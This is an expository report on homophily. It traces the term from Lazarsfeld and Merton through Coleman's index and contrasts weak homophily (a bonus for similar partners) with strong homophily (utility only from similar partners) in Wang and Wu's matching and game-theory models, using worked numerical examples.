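# Weak and Strong Homophily: Preferences for Similar Partners in Matching and Network Models

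## What is homophily, and when is it a preference?

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others who are like them in ethnicity, age, religion, schooling, caste or opinion. Sociologists mostly use the word for a pattern in who befriends, marries or works beside whom. Game theorists and economists often use it more narrowly for a preference, meaning that a person gets more out of a partner who resembles them. Under weak homophily, a similar partner adds a bonus to the value of the interaction. Under strong homophily, also known as parochialism, only similar partners bring any utility. The pattern and the preference are easy to confuse because a preference for similar partners produces the pattern, but several other things also produce it.

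Homophily has consequences whatever its cause. People hear about jobs, schools and investments from the people they know. Jackson (2025) points out in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* that a person with no friends in an industry that hires by referral is effectively shut out of it. Jackson also reports that a measure of how little communities are divided by socio-economic status predicts two thirds of the variation in upward mobility between communities.

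### The history of the word

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the term "homophily" in print in 1954, in an essay on friendship in two American housing projects. Craftown, in New Jersey, housed about 700 white families, and Hilltown, in western Pennsylvania, housed about 800 black and white families. They defined homophily as a tendency for friendships to form "between those who are alike in some designated ...", and heterophily as a tendency for them to form between people who differ. They also distinguished status homophily (likeness in characteristics such as race, sex, age and education) from value homophily (likeness in attitudes and beliefs).

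The evidence behind the new word was fairly weak. In *Homophily*, Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) re-examined the archive of the Hilltown survey, which had asked residents to name their three closest friends and to say whether black and white people should live together in housing projects. Residents with liberal views on race made up 34% of the white respondents, and 45% of their friendships were with other liberals. "Illiberals" made up 21%, and 24% of their friendships were with other illiberals. Lazarsfeld and Merton left black residents out of this analysis because 88% of them gave liberal answers, which left few others to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the result for illiberals was not statistically significant, as Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) note in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*. The same article cites a footnote from the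 1954 essay that later users of the term often forgot, which says that homophily and heterophily "are descriptive, not interpretative, concepts", meaning that they describe a correlation between friends' attributes without specifying its cause.

Half a century of data then made the correlation one of the most solid findings in sociology. The standard review, *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), defines homophily as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones. It reports homophily in marriage, friendship, advice at work and even appearing together in public, with race and ethnicity as the deepest divide in the United States. One national survey it cites asked Americans with whom they discussed important matters. Only 8% of those who named at least two people named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing that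 random choice would produce.

Usage has since split. In *Birds of a Feather*, a chapter that looks back on the review, the sociologists McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2021) insist that homophily is a property of social systems, not a synonym for liking similar others. Kretschmer, Leszczensky and McMillan (2024), also sociologists, define it in *Strong ties, strong homophily?* as a preference for associating with similar others. The economists Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, also treat it as part of agents' preferences. It helps to use "homophily" alone for the tendency, and "weak" or "strong homophily" only for a preference.

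Some sociologists speak of "strong-tie" and "weak-tie" homophily, which is a different distinction from the one between strong and weak homophily in this report. Their terms describe how close a relationship is, such as best friends versus acquaintances. Kretschmer and colleagues found, among more than 20,000 adolescents in five countries, that similarity matters more in close ties than in loose ones.

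### Group sizes, meetings and tastes

A segregated pattern of friendships can come from the sizes of the groups, from biased meetings or from preference.

A large group can have mostly same-type friendships even if nobody cares about type, the characteristic by which people count as similar or different. Suppose a school has 700 students of one type and 300 of another, and each student has ten friends picked at random. The average majority student has seven friends of their own type and three of the other, while the average minority student has three of their own type and seven of the other. Minority students average more cross-type friendships because each of the 2,100 such friendships includes one student from each group, and the minority has fewer students to share them.

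People do not meet at random, though. They meet neighbours, classmates and colleagues, groups that are usually already sorted in some way. McPherson and colleagues report that 88% of third-graders' friendships in one study were with children in their own grade, and that schools which group pupils into classes by achievement also bring together children of similar background. In a national study of American workplaces, 34% of establishments were entirely white. Someone who makes friends at work in one of them will have white friends, whatever their tastes. Sorting by one trait can also divide friendships by another. If ethnicity is correlated with income, and income determines where people live, friendships will divide by ethnicity as a by-product. A meeting bias exists when people meet their own type more often than its share of the population implies.

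The remaining explanation is preference, but a friendship depends on the choices of both people. Pin and Rogers (2015), in *Stochastic network formation and homophily*, therefore list the choices of a group's own members and the choices of everyone else as separate possible causes, alongside biased meetings. A table of friendships can look the same whether a minority keeps to itself or the majority keeps it out.

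For some characteristics, causation may also run the other way, because friends become more alike. Surveys in the 1970s that followed the same teenagers over time showed that marijuana smokers had marijuana-smoking friends mostly because they had chosen them, and less because friends had influenced one another. This is hardly a problem for ethnicity or caste, and most of the economic models take types as given.

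### Baseline homophily, inbreeding homophily and Coleman's index

Researchers can at least account for the effect of group size. In the notation of *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007), w is a group's share of the population and H is the share of its members' friendships that stay within the group. If friendships formed uniformly at random, H would equal w, which is called baseline homophily. A group shows inbreeding homophily (the term has nothing to do with kinship here) if H is greater than w, and heterophily if H is less than w.

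The plain difference H − w is a poor measure of how strong the bias is, because a large group has little room above its baseline. The sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1958 to divide by that room:

IH = (H − w) / (1 − w)

The index is 0 at the baseline, 1 when a group has no outside friends, and negative under heterophily. For example, if a group is 30% of a school and has 65% same-type friends, its excess over the baseline is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. The largest possible excess is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the index is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, halfway between random mixing and complete separation.

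The correction can be large. A group with 96% same-type friends has an index of 0.2 if it makes up 95% of the population, but about 0.96 if it makes up 5%. Currarini and colleagues give a real example from a large American survey of adolescents. In one high school, 51% of students were white and 38% were black, and in each of these groups 85% of friendships were with members of the same group. The index is 0.69 for the white students and 0.76 for the black students.

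Cruder measures, such as the E-I index, do not adjust for group size. The index is cross-type ties minus same-type ties, divided by total ties, so it runs from −1 to +1. The tutorial *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025) warns that a score of 0 does not mean random mixing. The 30% group with 65% same-type friends scores −0.30, but would score +0.40 under random mixing.

Coleman's index needs a correction in very small populations because nobody can befriend themselves. In a class of 20 with six students of one type, each of the six has five same-type classmates among 19, or 26%, although the type makes up 30% of the class. The difference is negligible in a school of a thousand. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (2026), a study of school classrooms, excludes each student from the count of their available classmates.

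An index of 0.5 can have several causes, and the index does not show which one produced it. Suppose nobody has any preference about types, but students make half of their friends in clubs that contain only their own type and the other half at random from the whole school. The 30% group then has 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 65% same-type friends. Now suppose there are no clubs and students meet at random, but members of the group befriend every student of their own type whom they meet and only 23% of the others. Out of 100 meetings, 30 are with their own type and yield 30 friendships, and 70 are with the other type and yield about 16, so the same-type share is 30 out of 46, which is again 65%. The share is also 65% if members of the group would befriend anyone they meet but students of the other type decline 77% of the time.

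McPherson and colleagues use the term inbreeding homophily for the combined effects of clubs and workplaces, correlated characteristics and personal preference, and they say that it does not in any sense indicate pure choice. A high homophily index is therefore compatible with a weak preference, a strong one or none. Distinguishing between these requires extra data or a model of how people meet and choose.

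### Utility, equilibrium and stability

Models of choice instead start from an assumed preference and work out who ends up with whom. This requires a few concepts from game theory.

Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. It can differ from the material payoff, which is the gain an outsider would measure. If a joint project would earn Ana 500 euros with Carl and 400 with Bea, but Ana chooses Bea because they come from the same town, then her utility is higher with Bea even though her material payoff is lower. Models represent a preference for similar partners through this difference between utility and material payoff.

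A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose two partners each choose to work or shirk, and each cares only about their own payoff. If both work, each gets 3. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gets 4 and the worker gets 0. If both shirk, each gets 1. Both working is not an equilibrium, because either partner could go from 3 to 4 by shirking. Both shirking is an equilibrium, because a partner who switched to working would fall from 1 to 0.

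A blocking pair is two agents who would both be strictly better off leaving their current partners for each other. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1962. Suppose Ana lives with Carl and Bea lives with Dan. Ana and Bea each get a payoff of 2 from their current flatmate and would each get 3 from living together. They form a blocking pair, whether or not Carl and Dan agree to the change. If Bea already got 3 from Dan, she and Ana would not be a blocking pair, because Bea would gain nothing by moving.

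Wang and Wu define an outcome as who is paired with whom and what each person does. An outcome is stable if every pair plays a Nash equilibrium and no blocking pair exists. Two people form a blocking pair only if they would also play an equilibrium with each other. In the game above, two selfish agents therefore cannot leave their partners on a promise that both will work, because each would then shirk. In the flat-sharing example, Ana with Bea and Carl with Dan is stable as long as all that matters is who lives with whom, since neither woman can do better and the men have no one else to pair with.

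A stable set of pairs does not always exist. Suppose Ana likes Bea best, Bea likes Carl best, Carl likes Ana best, and all three rank Dan last. Whoever is paired with Dan can always lure away one of the other two, so the pairs never settle. Wang and Wu avoid this problem by assuming a population so large that single individuals do not matter, which ensures that a stable outcome exists. They also assume that agents find new partners without effort and consider only the immediate gain. They call this a first-order approximation, which seems reasonable for a theory but less realistic for a housing market.

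Assortative matching is a pattern in which similar people are paired together, and it is perfect when no pair mixes types. If Ana and Bea are northerners and Carl and Dan are southerners, the stable outcome above is perfectly assortative. The pattern can arise even if nobody wants a similar partner. Suppose four workers have skills 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each wants the most skilled partner they can get. The top two choose each other, which leaves the bottom two to pair up. Workers end up with partners of similar skill, although the least skilled worker would rather have had the most skilled. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of sorting a central subject of matching theory in 1973.

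Unlike flat-sharing, friendship allows people to have many partners at once, and economists use a different test for networks. A network is pairwise stable if nobody gains by cutting a link and no two unlinked agents both gain by adding one. Suppose each person in a link puts in time and effort worth 2 and gets a benefit of 3 if the other person is of the same type, or 1 if not. Among two northerners and one southerner, the only pairwise stable network links the two northerners and leaves the southerner alone. This remains true if the southerner values northern friends at 5, because the northerners would still lose by linking to the southerner.

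## What is the difference between a bonus for similar partners and utility only from similar partners?

In the example above, Ana turned down a project worth 500 euros with Carl for one worth 400 with Bea, because she and Bea come from the same town. Two different preferences could explain this. Working with someone from home may be worth an extra 150 euros to her, in which case Carl could persuade her by offering 600. Or she may get nothing from working with Carl, in which case no offer would be enough. Economists write these preferences as two formulas, which differ in more ways than the words "weak" and "strong" suggest.

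### The two formulas

Both formulas start from the interaction value v, which is what an agent gets from an interaction before counting the partner's type. They also use an indicator, 1{same type}, which equals 1 if the partner is of the same type and 0 if not. Weak homophily adds a fixed bonus b for a similar partner:

u = v + b · 1{same type}

Strong homophily multiplies v by the indicator, so that an outsider (a partner of another type) is worth zero:

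u = v · 1{same type}

Wang and Wu use two versions of each formula. In the "selfish" version, v is the agent's own material payoff. In the "efficient" version, v is the sum of the two partners' material payoffs, so the agent values a euro for the partner as much as a euro for themselves. An efficient agent could be an impartial utilitarian, who wants the best total result for the pair, or an altruist who happens to give the partner's payoff equal weight.

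The game from the previous section, in which two partners each work or shirk, illustrates the formulas. Each partner earns 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk. If only one works, the worker earns 0 and the shirker earns 4. The table gives the utility of an efficient agent, with a bonus of 2 in the weak case.

| What the partners do | v (total payoff) | Weak, same type | Weak, other type | Strong, same type | Strong, other type |
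|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| One works, one shirks | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both shirk | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In Wang and Wu's model, an agent's type is the preference itself, not ethnicity or a home town. A strongly homophilous efficient agent gets utility only from another agent who wants to maximise the total payoff and who gets utility only from another such agent, and so on. Economists have worked out how to define preferences that depend on other people's preferences in this way, although the definition sounds circular. Taken literally, the definition means that an agent with a bonus of 2 counts an agent with a bonus of 3 as an outsider, even if they agree about everything else. Wang and Wu also suggest a more natural reading, in which people care about a characteristic that always goes together with the preference, either visible, like physical appearance,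 or hidden, like empathy. The comparisons below don't depend on which reading is right, and "type" can just as well mean a home town.

### How the terms changed

The terminology changed between versions of the paper. In the October 2023 version, *Partner Choice and Morality*, Wang and Wu (2023) divided homophily into a weak and a strong form and called the strong form parochialism. The March 2025 version, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, kept this division but changed the symbol for the bonus from λ to α. By April 2025, the general term had become "affinity bias", which was divided into homophily and parochialism, and "homophily" meant only the bonus.

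In the August 2026 version, weak homophily is no longer among the main classes of preference. Wang and Wu now concentrate on two classes, parochialism and one unrelated to similarity. People in the second class value their own payoff if the pair's total payoff is as high as possible, and get zero utility otherwise. This preference has the same all-or-nothing structure as strong homophily, but the condition is efficient play instead of a similar partner.

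Other researchers use "parochialism" in different senses. Wang and Wu mention one group of authors who use it to mean a preference for favouring one's own group, and another pair who use it to mean hostility towards other groups. Strong homophily differs from hostility because, in the table, a strongly homophilous agent with an outsider gets 0 whether the outsider does well or badly, and so would not give up anything to harm them. In a 2017 model, the economist Jonathan Newton uses the word for agents who only ever pair with each other. Newton assumes this separation, whereas Wang and Wu assume only the preference and then work out whether the agents separate.

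### What an outsider can offer

A weakly homophilous agent prefers an outsider whenever the outsider's v is greater than a similar partner's v plus b. In the table, working together with an outsider is worth 6 and shirking together with a similar partner is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so the agent prefers the outsider. For a strongly homophilous agent, the same options are worth 0 and 2, so the agent prefers to shirk with the similar partner.

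A weakly homophilous agent can still prefer every similar partner to every outsider. In the table, v ranges from 2 to 6, so this happens whenever the bonus is greater than 4. With a bonus of 5, for example, similar partners are worth 11, 9 or 7, while outsiders are worth 6, 4 or 2. The name "weak" is therefore somewhat misleading, because it describes the shape of the preference and doesn't limit the size of the bonus. If we observe only that a person always chooses similar partners, we can't conclude that their homophily is strong in this sense.

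Even if the bonus is huge, the two preferences differ when an agent ends up with an outsider. Under weak homophily, the agent then has the same utility as someone without homophily, so they still want the interaction to go well. An efficient agent will work, because working raises the total payoff from 2 to 4 if the outsider shirks and from 4 to 6 if the outsider works. The bonus doesn't change how the agent treats outsiders or similar partners, because it depends only on who the partner is and so adds the same amount to the utility of every action with a given partner.

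Under strong homophily, an agent earns 0 with an outsider whatever either of them does. Working, shirking and tossing a coin to decide are equally good for the agent, so any of them can be part of a Nash equilibrium, and the formula doesn't predict how agents with strong homophily treat outsiders. The agent's choice can matter a lot to the outsider, since a selfish shirker earns 4 if the agent works and only 1 if the agent shirks too. The outsider's behaviour can't lower the agent's payoff, which becomes important when agents cannot see each other's types.

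### Where zero lies

Since strong homophily sets the utility from every outsider to zero, Ana's choice can depend on what else is worth zero. Suppose both of her projects cost her 450 euros up front and she has to take one of them. She would lose 50 euros with Bea and gain 50 with Carl. If she is strongly homophilous and v is her net gain, her utility is −50 with Bea and 0 with Carl, so she chooses Carl. She would choose him even if his project lost her thousands of euros, because her utility from it would still be 0. The formula was supposed to keep Ana with people from her home town, but here it makes her avoid them. With a bonus of 150 euros, she would choose Bea, who would be worth −50 + 150 = 100, while Carl would be worth only 50.

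Wang and Wu avoid this problem by adding a constant to all material payoffs so that none is negative. They say this loses no generality, since everyone in the model must have a partner and nobody can compare a partner with being alone. This is clearly right for weak homophily, because if every v rises by 10, every utility rises by 10 and no comparison changes.

For strong homophily, a constant c has a different effect:

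(v + c) · 1{same type} = v · 1{same type} + c · 1{same type}

The constant added to payoffs becomes a bonus for similar partners. When outcomes are certain, this doesn't change agents' choices as long as similar partners were already worth more than zero, because agents already preferred them. The proof that strongly homophilous agents leave outsiders when types are visible still holds, since it only requires that playing well with one's own type brings more than zero. But an agent whose payoffs have been raised by 10 and one whose payoffs have been raised by 100 have different preferences, and they would choose differently when outcomes are uncertain.

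Whether payoffs can be zero also matters. The March 2025 version allows it, while the October 2023 version requires payoffs to be strictly positive. In the game above, a selfish agent who works while a similar partner shirks earns 0. If that agent is strongly homophilous, this outcome is exactly as good for them as any interaction with an outsider, so it gives them no reason to prefer their own type.

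### Does strong homophily always put similarity first?

A lexicographic preference ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if they share the first. Someone with a lexicographic preference for similarity would rank every similar partner above every outsider and consider v only when comparing two similar partners or two outsiders. Wang and Wu write that strong homophily is lexicographic and weak homophily is not.

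This is only partly true, even when all outcomes are certain. A strongly homophilous agent ranks similar partners above outsiders (if payoffs are positive) and ranks similar partners by v, but it is indifferent between outsiders, whereas a lexicographic agent would rank them by v too. The weak formula with a bonus of 5 does give the lexicographic order, with utilities of 11, 9 and 7 for similar partners and 6, 4 and 2 for outsiders. A large enough bonus always exists in Wang and Wu's model, because they assume a finite number of actions, which guarantees a best and a worst interaction.

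The claim has a bigger problem when there is risk. Suppose an agent can have a similar partner worth 3 for certain, or else take a gamble with a 50% chance of a similar partner worth 8 and a 50% chance of an outsider. A lexicographic agent would take the certain partner, because that doubles the probability of ending up with their own type. The strongly homophilous agent compares expected utilities, which are utilities weighted by their probabilities:

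0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, which is more than 3

So the agent accepts an even chance of an outsider for a chance at a more valuable similar partner. A 40% chance of the partner worth 8 would also be enough (0.4 × 8 = 3.2), and so would a 1% chance of a similar partner worth 301. An agent with strong homophily won't give up a similar partner for any outsider, however valuable, but will accept a lower probability of a similar partner if that partner is valuable enough.

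A weakly homophilous agent can be more cautious than a strongly homophilous one. Suppose the outsider in the gamble is worth 6 and the bonus is 10. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (8 + 10) + 0.5 × 6 = 12, while the certain similar partner is worth 3 + 10 = 13. The weakly homophilous agent therefore chooses the certain similar partner, while the strongly homophilous agent takes the gamble.

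The choice of zero also affects this decision. If the strongly homophilous agent's payoffs all rise by 10, except the 0 from losing the gamble, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9 and the certain partner 13, so the agent no longer gambles.

If agents maximise expected utility, no choice of numbers can make the strong formula fully lexicographic under risk. If one similar partner is worth 8, another is worth 3, and an outsider is worth less than either, an agent will prefer a gamble between the first partner and the outsider to the certainty of the second, as long as the chance of getting the first is high enough, even if it is below 100%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this property, called continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory in the 1940s, and lexicographic preferences violate it. This matters for Wang and Wu's model because agents in it who cannot see a partner's type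 calculate expected utilities.

The August 2026 version calls the preference "hierarchical". Wang and Wu explain there that agents first aim to find their own type, and maximise the joint payoff once they have. "Hierarchical" is more accurate than "lexicographic" because it does not imply any ranking of outsiders, but it still overstates how firmly similarity comes first when agents face risk.

### Is strong homophily just a very large bonus?

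Wang and Wu are right that strong homophily is not what weak homophily becomes when the bonus grows without limit. But their appeal to lexicographic preferences is not the best argument for this.

As b grows, the utility from a similar partner under weak homophily grows with it and never settles down. But multiplying or dividing a utility function by a positive number does not change any choice, so one can divide by b and see what happens:

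u / b = v / b + 1{same type}

Since v has a maximum, v / b shrinks towards zero as b grows, leaving only the indicator. For example, the table gives v = 6 for working with a similar partner who also works, v = 2 for shirking together with a similar partner, and v = 6 for working together with an outsider. With a bonus of 10, the utilities after division by b are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.6. With a bonus of 100 they are 1.06, 1.02 and 0.06, and with a bonus of 1,000 they are 1.006, 1.002 and 0.006, approaching 1, 1 and 0. Under strong homophily, by contrast, the utilities are 6, 2 and 0.

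An agent at the limit would care only about similarity, so it would be just as happy with a similar partner who shirks as with one who works, while a strongly homophilous agent cares very much whether a similar partner works. In the gamble described above, the agent at the limit would also always take the certain similar partner.

A finite bonus exactly reproduces strong homophily in the special case where every outsider offers the same value, w, and the bonus is also w. Similar partners are then worth v + w and outsiders are worth w. These are the utilities under strong homophily with w added to each, so the agent makes the same choices, including choices between gambles. If Carl and every other outsider always offer Ana 500 euros, nobody could tell from her choices whether she is strongly homophilous or has a bonus of 500. The two preferences can lead to different choices only when outsiders'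 offers vary. If Carl offered 1,000 and Bea offered 400, Ana would choose Carl if she had the bonus, since Bea would be worth only 900 to her. If she were strongly homophilous, she would still choose Bea, as if her bonus had risen to 1,000.

### Is it a matter of duty?

In moral philosophy, consequentialists judge actions by their results, and deontologists judge them by rules or duties that hold whatever the results. Wang and Wu call weak homophily consequentialist because whether the agent prefers their own type depends on how the game turns out, and strong homophily deontological because the agent prefers their own type "regardless of the game's consequences".

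This accurately describes whom the agent chooses when payoffs are certain and positive, but the same is true under weak homophily with a large enough bonus. The bonus is the part of the two formulas that ignores consequences, because it is the same size whether the partners prosper or fail. Under strong homophily, a similar partner is worth exactly as much as the interaction produces. The word "deontological" would be a much better fit for the agent who cares only about the indicator.

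The label fits even less well as a description of what agents do once they have a partner. Wang and Wu themselves model a deontological agent as one who follows Kant's idea of acting only in ways that one could want everybody to act. In the game above, a Kantian agent compares 3, the payoff if everyone works, with 1, the payoff if everyone shirks, and therefore works, even with a partner who is known to shirk. A strongly homophilous selfish agent who has found a similar partner shirks, because shirking beside a worker yields 4 and working yields only 3. With an outsider, the same agent has no duties and no preference about what to do.

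### A discount in place of a bonus

There is another way to get from no bias to strong homophily, which is to let an interaction with an outsider keep only a fraction of its value. This fraction is the cross-type discount, written γ (gamma):

u = v with a partner of the same type
u = γ · v with a partner of another type

Some models of friendship networks multiply the value v of a dissimilar partner by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Type does not matter if γ is 1, and only similar partners provide utility if γ is 0, which is strong homophily. An agent prefers a dissimilar partner if γ times that partner's v is greater than the similar partner's v. At γ = 0.5, for example, the dissimilar partner's v must be more than twice the similar partner's.

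Ana's original choice of Bea for 400 euros over Carl for 500 fits any γ below 0.8, since 0.8 × 500 = 400. The table shows what she would do in other situations if she had a bonus of 150 euros, a γ of 0.7, or strong homophily. The numbers in brackets are her utilities from Bea and Carl, in that order.

| Net gain with Bea / Carl | Bonus of 150 | γ = 0.7 | Strong homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 500 | Bea (550, 500) | Bea (400, 350) | Bea (400, 0) |
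| 400 / 600 | Carl (550, 600) | Carl (400, 420) | Bea (400, 0) |
| 800 / 1,000 | Carl (950, 1,000) | Bea (800, 700) | Bea (800, 0) |
| 50 / 150 | Bea (200, 150) | Carl (50, 105) | Bea (50, 0) |
| −50 / 50 | Bea (100, 50) | Carl (−50, 35) | Carl (−50, 0) |

The third row doubles the stakes of the first. If Ana has a fixed bonus, she switches to Carl, because the gap between the two offers has grown from 100 to 200 euros while the bonus has stayed the same. With a discount she stays with Bea, since doubling both offers doubles both utilities. An experimenter could therefore test which formula fits a person better by raising the stakes and checking whether homophily weakens.

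The fourth row instead subtracts a cost of 350 euros from both of the original offers. The gap between them stays at 100 euros, so with the bonus Ana still chooses Bea. But her net gain from Carl is now three times her net gain from Bea, so with the 30% discount she chooses Carl. Like strong homophily, the discount depends on where zero lies, so a modeller has to decide whether to apply it to the gross or net value of an interaction. If both partners would bring a loss, the discount makes the outsider more attractive, because Ana counts only 70% of the loss from him.

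Strong homophily is the limit of the discount, but never of the bonus. As γ approaches 0, the utilities in the γ column approach those in the last column. The agent's behaviour towards outsiders still changes abruptly, because the agent becomes indifferent only when γ is exactly 0. With a γ of 0.01, an efficient agent who is stuck with an outsider still works, since 1% of a larger total is better than 1% of a smaller one.

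Neither a bonus nor a positive discount can therefore make people treat outsiders differently from similar partners once they have paired up, although this is a large part of what "favouring one's own group" ordinarily means. Wang and Wu give an example of a preference that does, in which the agent counts their own payoff and, if the partner is of the same type, the partner's payoff too. In the game above, such an agent works when paired with a similar partner, because that raises the total payoff, and shirks when paired with an outsider, because that gives the agent a higher payoff. If both partners work, the agent's utility is 6 with a similar partner and 3 with an outsider, the same as with a γ of 0.5. If the agent shirks while the partner works, the agent's utility is 4 in both cases, because the partner earns nothing.

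## Who pairs with whom when types are visible?

A bonus does not change how an agent treats a given partner, so it can only matter by changing which partner the agent chooses. In a model where everyone can see everyone else's type, Wang and Wu find that agents who value the total payoff separate from outsiders under any positive bonus, while selfish agents may do so only if the bonus is large. Strong homophily leads both kinds of agent to separate from outsiders.

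### The population and the game

The population is a continuum, so no single agent matters. Suppose it contains northerners, who have the homophilous preference under study, and southerners, who can have any preference. Every agent has exactly one partner, so mixed pairs contain as many northerners as southerners. If 70% of the population are northerners and one in seven of them has a southern partner, then 10% of the population are northerners in mixed pairs. Another 10% must be southerners in mixed pairs, which is one in three southerners.

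Both members of a blocking pair must strictly gain from leaving. Wang and Wu note that a stable outcome might not exist if only one of them had to strictly gain.

One of their games is the work-or-shirk game with different payoffs. Each partner gets 4 if both work and 3 if both shirk. If only one works, the worker gets 0 and the shirker gets 5. The pair's total is 8 if both work, 6 if both shirk and 5 if only one works.

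### Agents who value the total payoff

Suppose the northerners value their pair's total payoff (that is, they are efficient) and get a bonus b for a northern partner. Let M be the highest total any pair can produce, which is 8 in this game. The proof that northerners pair only with each other has three steps.

1. Efficient play is an equilibrium between two northerners. If both work and one switches to shirking, the total falls from 8 to 5 and the bonus stays the same. In any other game, too, nobody can raise a total that is already at its maximum.
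2. No northerners stay with southerners. A northerner with a southern partner gets at most M, because no pair produces more. If some share of the northerners had southern partners, two of them could leave, play efficiently with each other and get M + b each. This is more than M for any positive b, so they would be a blocking pair.
3. Northerners play efficiently with each other. If some northern pairs produced less than M, one member from each of two such pairs could leave and get M + b together.

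The same steps work for strong homophily. A northerner then gets 0 with a southerner and M with another northerner, so in the second step we compare M with 0.

The proof doesn't depend on the southerners' preferences. Even if they all prefer northern partners, they pair with each other because no northerner is available. One group's preference is therefore enough to separate both. The argument also extends to many types, so efficient agents with a bonus of 2 would separate from those with a bonus of 3.

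A tiny bonus is enough because a southerner can never offer an efficient agent more than another northerner can. Even without a bonus, a northerner would leave a southerner who shirks, since the pair's total is at most 6. The bonus matters only when a southerner also plays efficiently, because it breaks the tie between that southerner and another northerner.

This tie can hurt the northerners. Suppose a pair reaches its highest total, 10, only if one partner gets 2 and the other gets 8. An efficient agent without a bonus will take the 2 every time, because it cares only about the total. A southerner who insists on the better role can therefore exploit northerners indefinitely, and this affects which preferences evolution favours. A northerner with any positive bonus leaves.

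### How large a bonus do selfish agents need?

Now suppose the northerners are selfish. Two northerners paired together will both shirk, so each gets 3. Suppose the southerners care only about doing their share of the work, so they always work. A northerner who shirks beside a southerner gets 5, and the southerner has no reason to leave.

Two northerners with southern partners could leave for each other, but each would go from 5 to 3 + b, so they leave only if b is greater than 2. With a discount instead of a bonus, they leave if 5γ is less than 3, or γ is below 0.6. Strongly homophilous northerners go from 0 to 3, so they always leave. If southerners offered 1,000 instead of 5, the bonus would have to exceed 997, but strongly homophilous agents would still leave.

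Selfish agents value only their own share of the total, so an outsider can appeal to them by accepting a small share and leaving them an unusually large one. This doesn't work with efficient agents, who value the total itself, because an outsider can't offer a higher total than northern pairs can already reach.

Wang and Wu prove that selfish agents sort perfectly if the bonus is larger than the highest payoff in the game. The bonus alone is then worth more than anything an outsider can offer. This condition is sufficient but usually much stricter than necessary. In the example, it requires a bonus above 5, although any bonus above 2 is enough.

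Perfect sorting can also occur in this model without any homophily. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, each partner chooses between actions A and B. Agents of the first type get 3 if the partners choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Agents of the second type get 4 if both choose A, 3 if the partners choose different actions and 0 if both choose B. In a mixed pair, the second type plays A and the first type plays B, and both get 3. But two agents of the second type can get 4 each by leaving their partners and pairing with each other, so no mixed pairs remain. Nobody's utility depends on their partner's type, and the types separate because they have different preferences over the pair's actions.

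### What do similar partners do together?

Some games have several equilibria, and the possibility of leaving determines which ones similar partners can play. Wang and Wu show this with a three-action game in which only two combinations of actions give any payoff.

| What the partners do | What they get |
|---|---|
| One plays A and the other plays C | 2 for the A player, 8 for the C player |
| Both play B | 3 each |
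| Anything else | Nothing |

Two selfish northerners can be in equilibrium with one playing A and the other playing C, or with both playing B. In the first equilibrium, the A player gets only 2 but would get 0 from either of the other actions. In the second, each player gets 3. The first has the higher total, 10 instead of 6, but it is unstable because the A players from two such pairs can leave for each other, play B and get 3 each. The abandoned C players can then pair up, but one of them has to play A and will also want to leave. Once everybody plays B, no pair can agree to play A and C, because whoever had to play A would fall from 3 to 2.

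Wang and Wu call the surviving equilibria "loser-best". To find them, take the utility of the worse-off partner in each equilibrium, and choose the equilibrium where this number is highest:

maximise min{u₁, u₂}

In a loser-best equilibrium, the worse-off partner gets at least as much as the worse-off partner would in any other equilibrium. If similar partners play an equilibrium that isn't loser-best, the worse-off partners from two pairs can both gain by leaving for each other and playing one that is. If they already play a loser-best equilibrium, no two of them can both gain by pairing up, because no equilibrium gives both partners more than the worse-off partner already gets.

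Efficient agents choose differently in the same game. Both partners value the combination of A and C at 10 and that of B and B at 6, so neither has a reason to leave. A bonus of any size doesn't help selfish agents reach the higher total, because it adds the same amount to every equilibrium between similar partners. Homophily can therefore produce perfect sorting and still leave the sorted pairs with low payoffs.

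The loser's payoff also determines how large a bonus selfish agents need. In another of Wang and Wu's games, a pair gets 2 and 8 if one plays A and the other plays C, as before. If one plays A and the other plays B, the A player gets 3 and the B player gets 5. All other combinations give both players 0. Suppose southerners always play B with northerners, who respond with A and get 3. Two northerners could get 10 together, more than the 6 they get in total with southern partners. But one of them would have to accept 2 instead of 3, and will do so only if 2 + b is greater than 3, so the threshold is a bonus of 1.

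This threshold depends on what partners can agree to. In the August 2026 version, Wang and Wu replace Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium. Partners can then let a shared signal, such as a coin toss, decide who does what, as long as each is willing to follow it. Two northerners can toss a coin for the better role and expect 5 each, so they leave the southerners without needing any bonus. In the game in the table, selfish partners can also toss a coin between A and C and expect 5 instead of 3.

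A coin doesn't help selfish partners in the March 2025 version of the game in the table, where someone who plays B against C gets 4. Whoever draws A would switch to B to get 4 instead of 2, so selfish partners would again get 3 each.

### What changes when partners can pay each other?

A payment between partners could serve the same purpose as the coin. If the northerner who gets 8 pays 2 to the one who gets 2, they end up with 6 and 4, both more than the 3 they each had with the southerners. Economists since Gary Becker have studied matching under the assumption, called transferable utility, that partners can divide what they produce however they like.

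The surplus of a pair is the total value that its partners can divide. Suppose the surplus is S(AA) = 10 for two agents of type A, S(BB) = 2 for two agents of type B, and S(AB) = 8 for a mixed pair. Without a bonus, two A agents can get 5 each and two B agents can get 1 each. A mixed pair can make both partners better off by giving 6 to A and 2 to B. The stable outcome therefore consists of mixed pairs, as long as there are equally many agents of each type.

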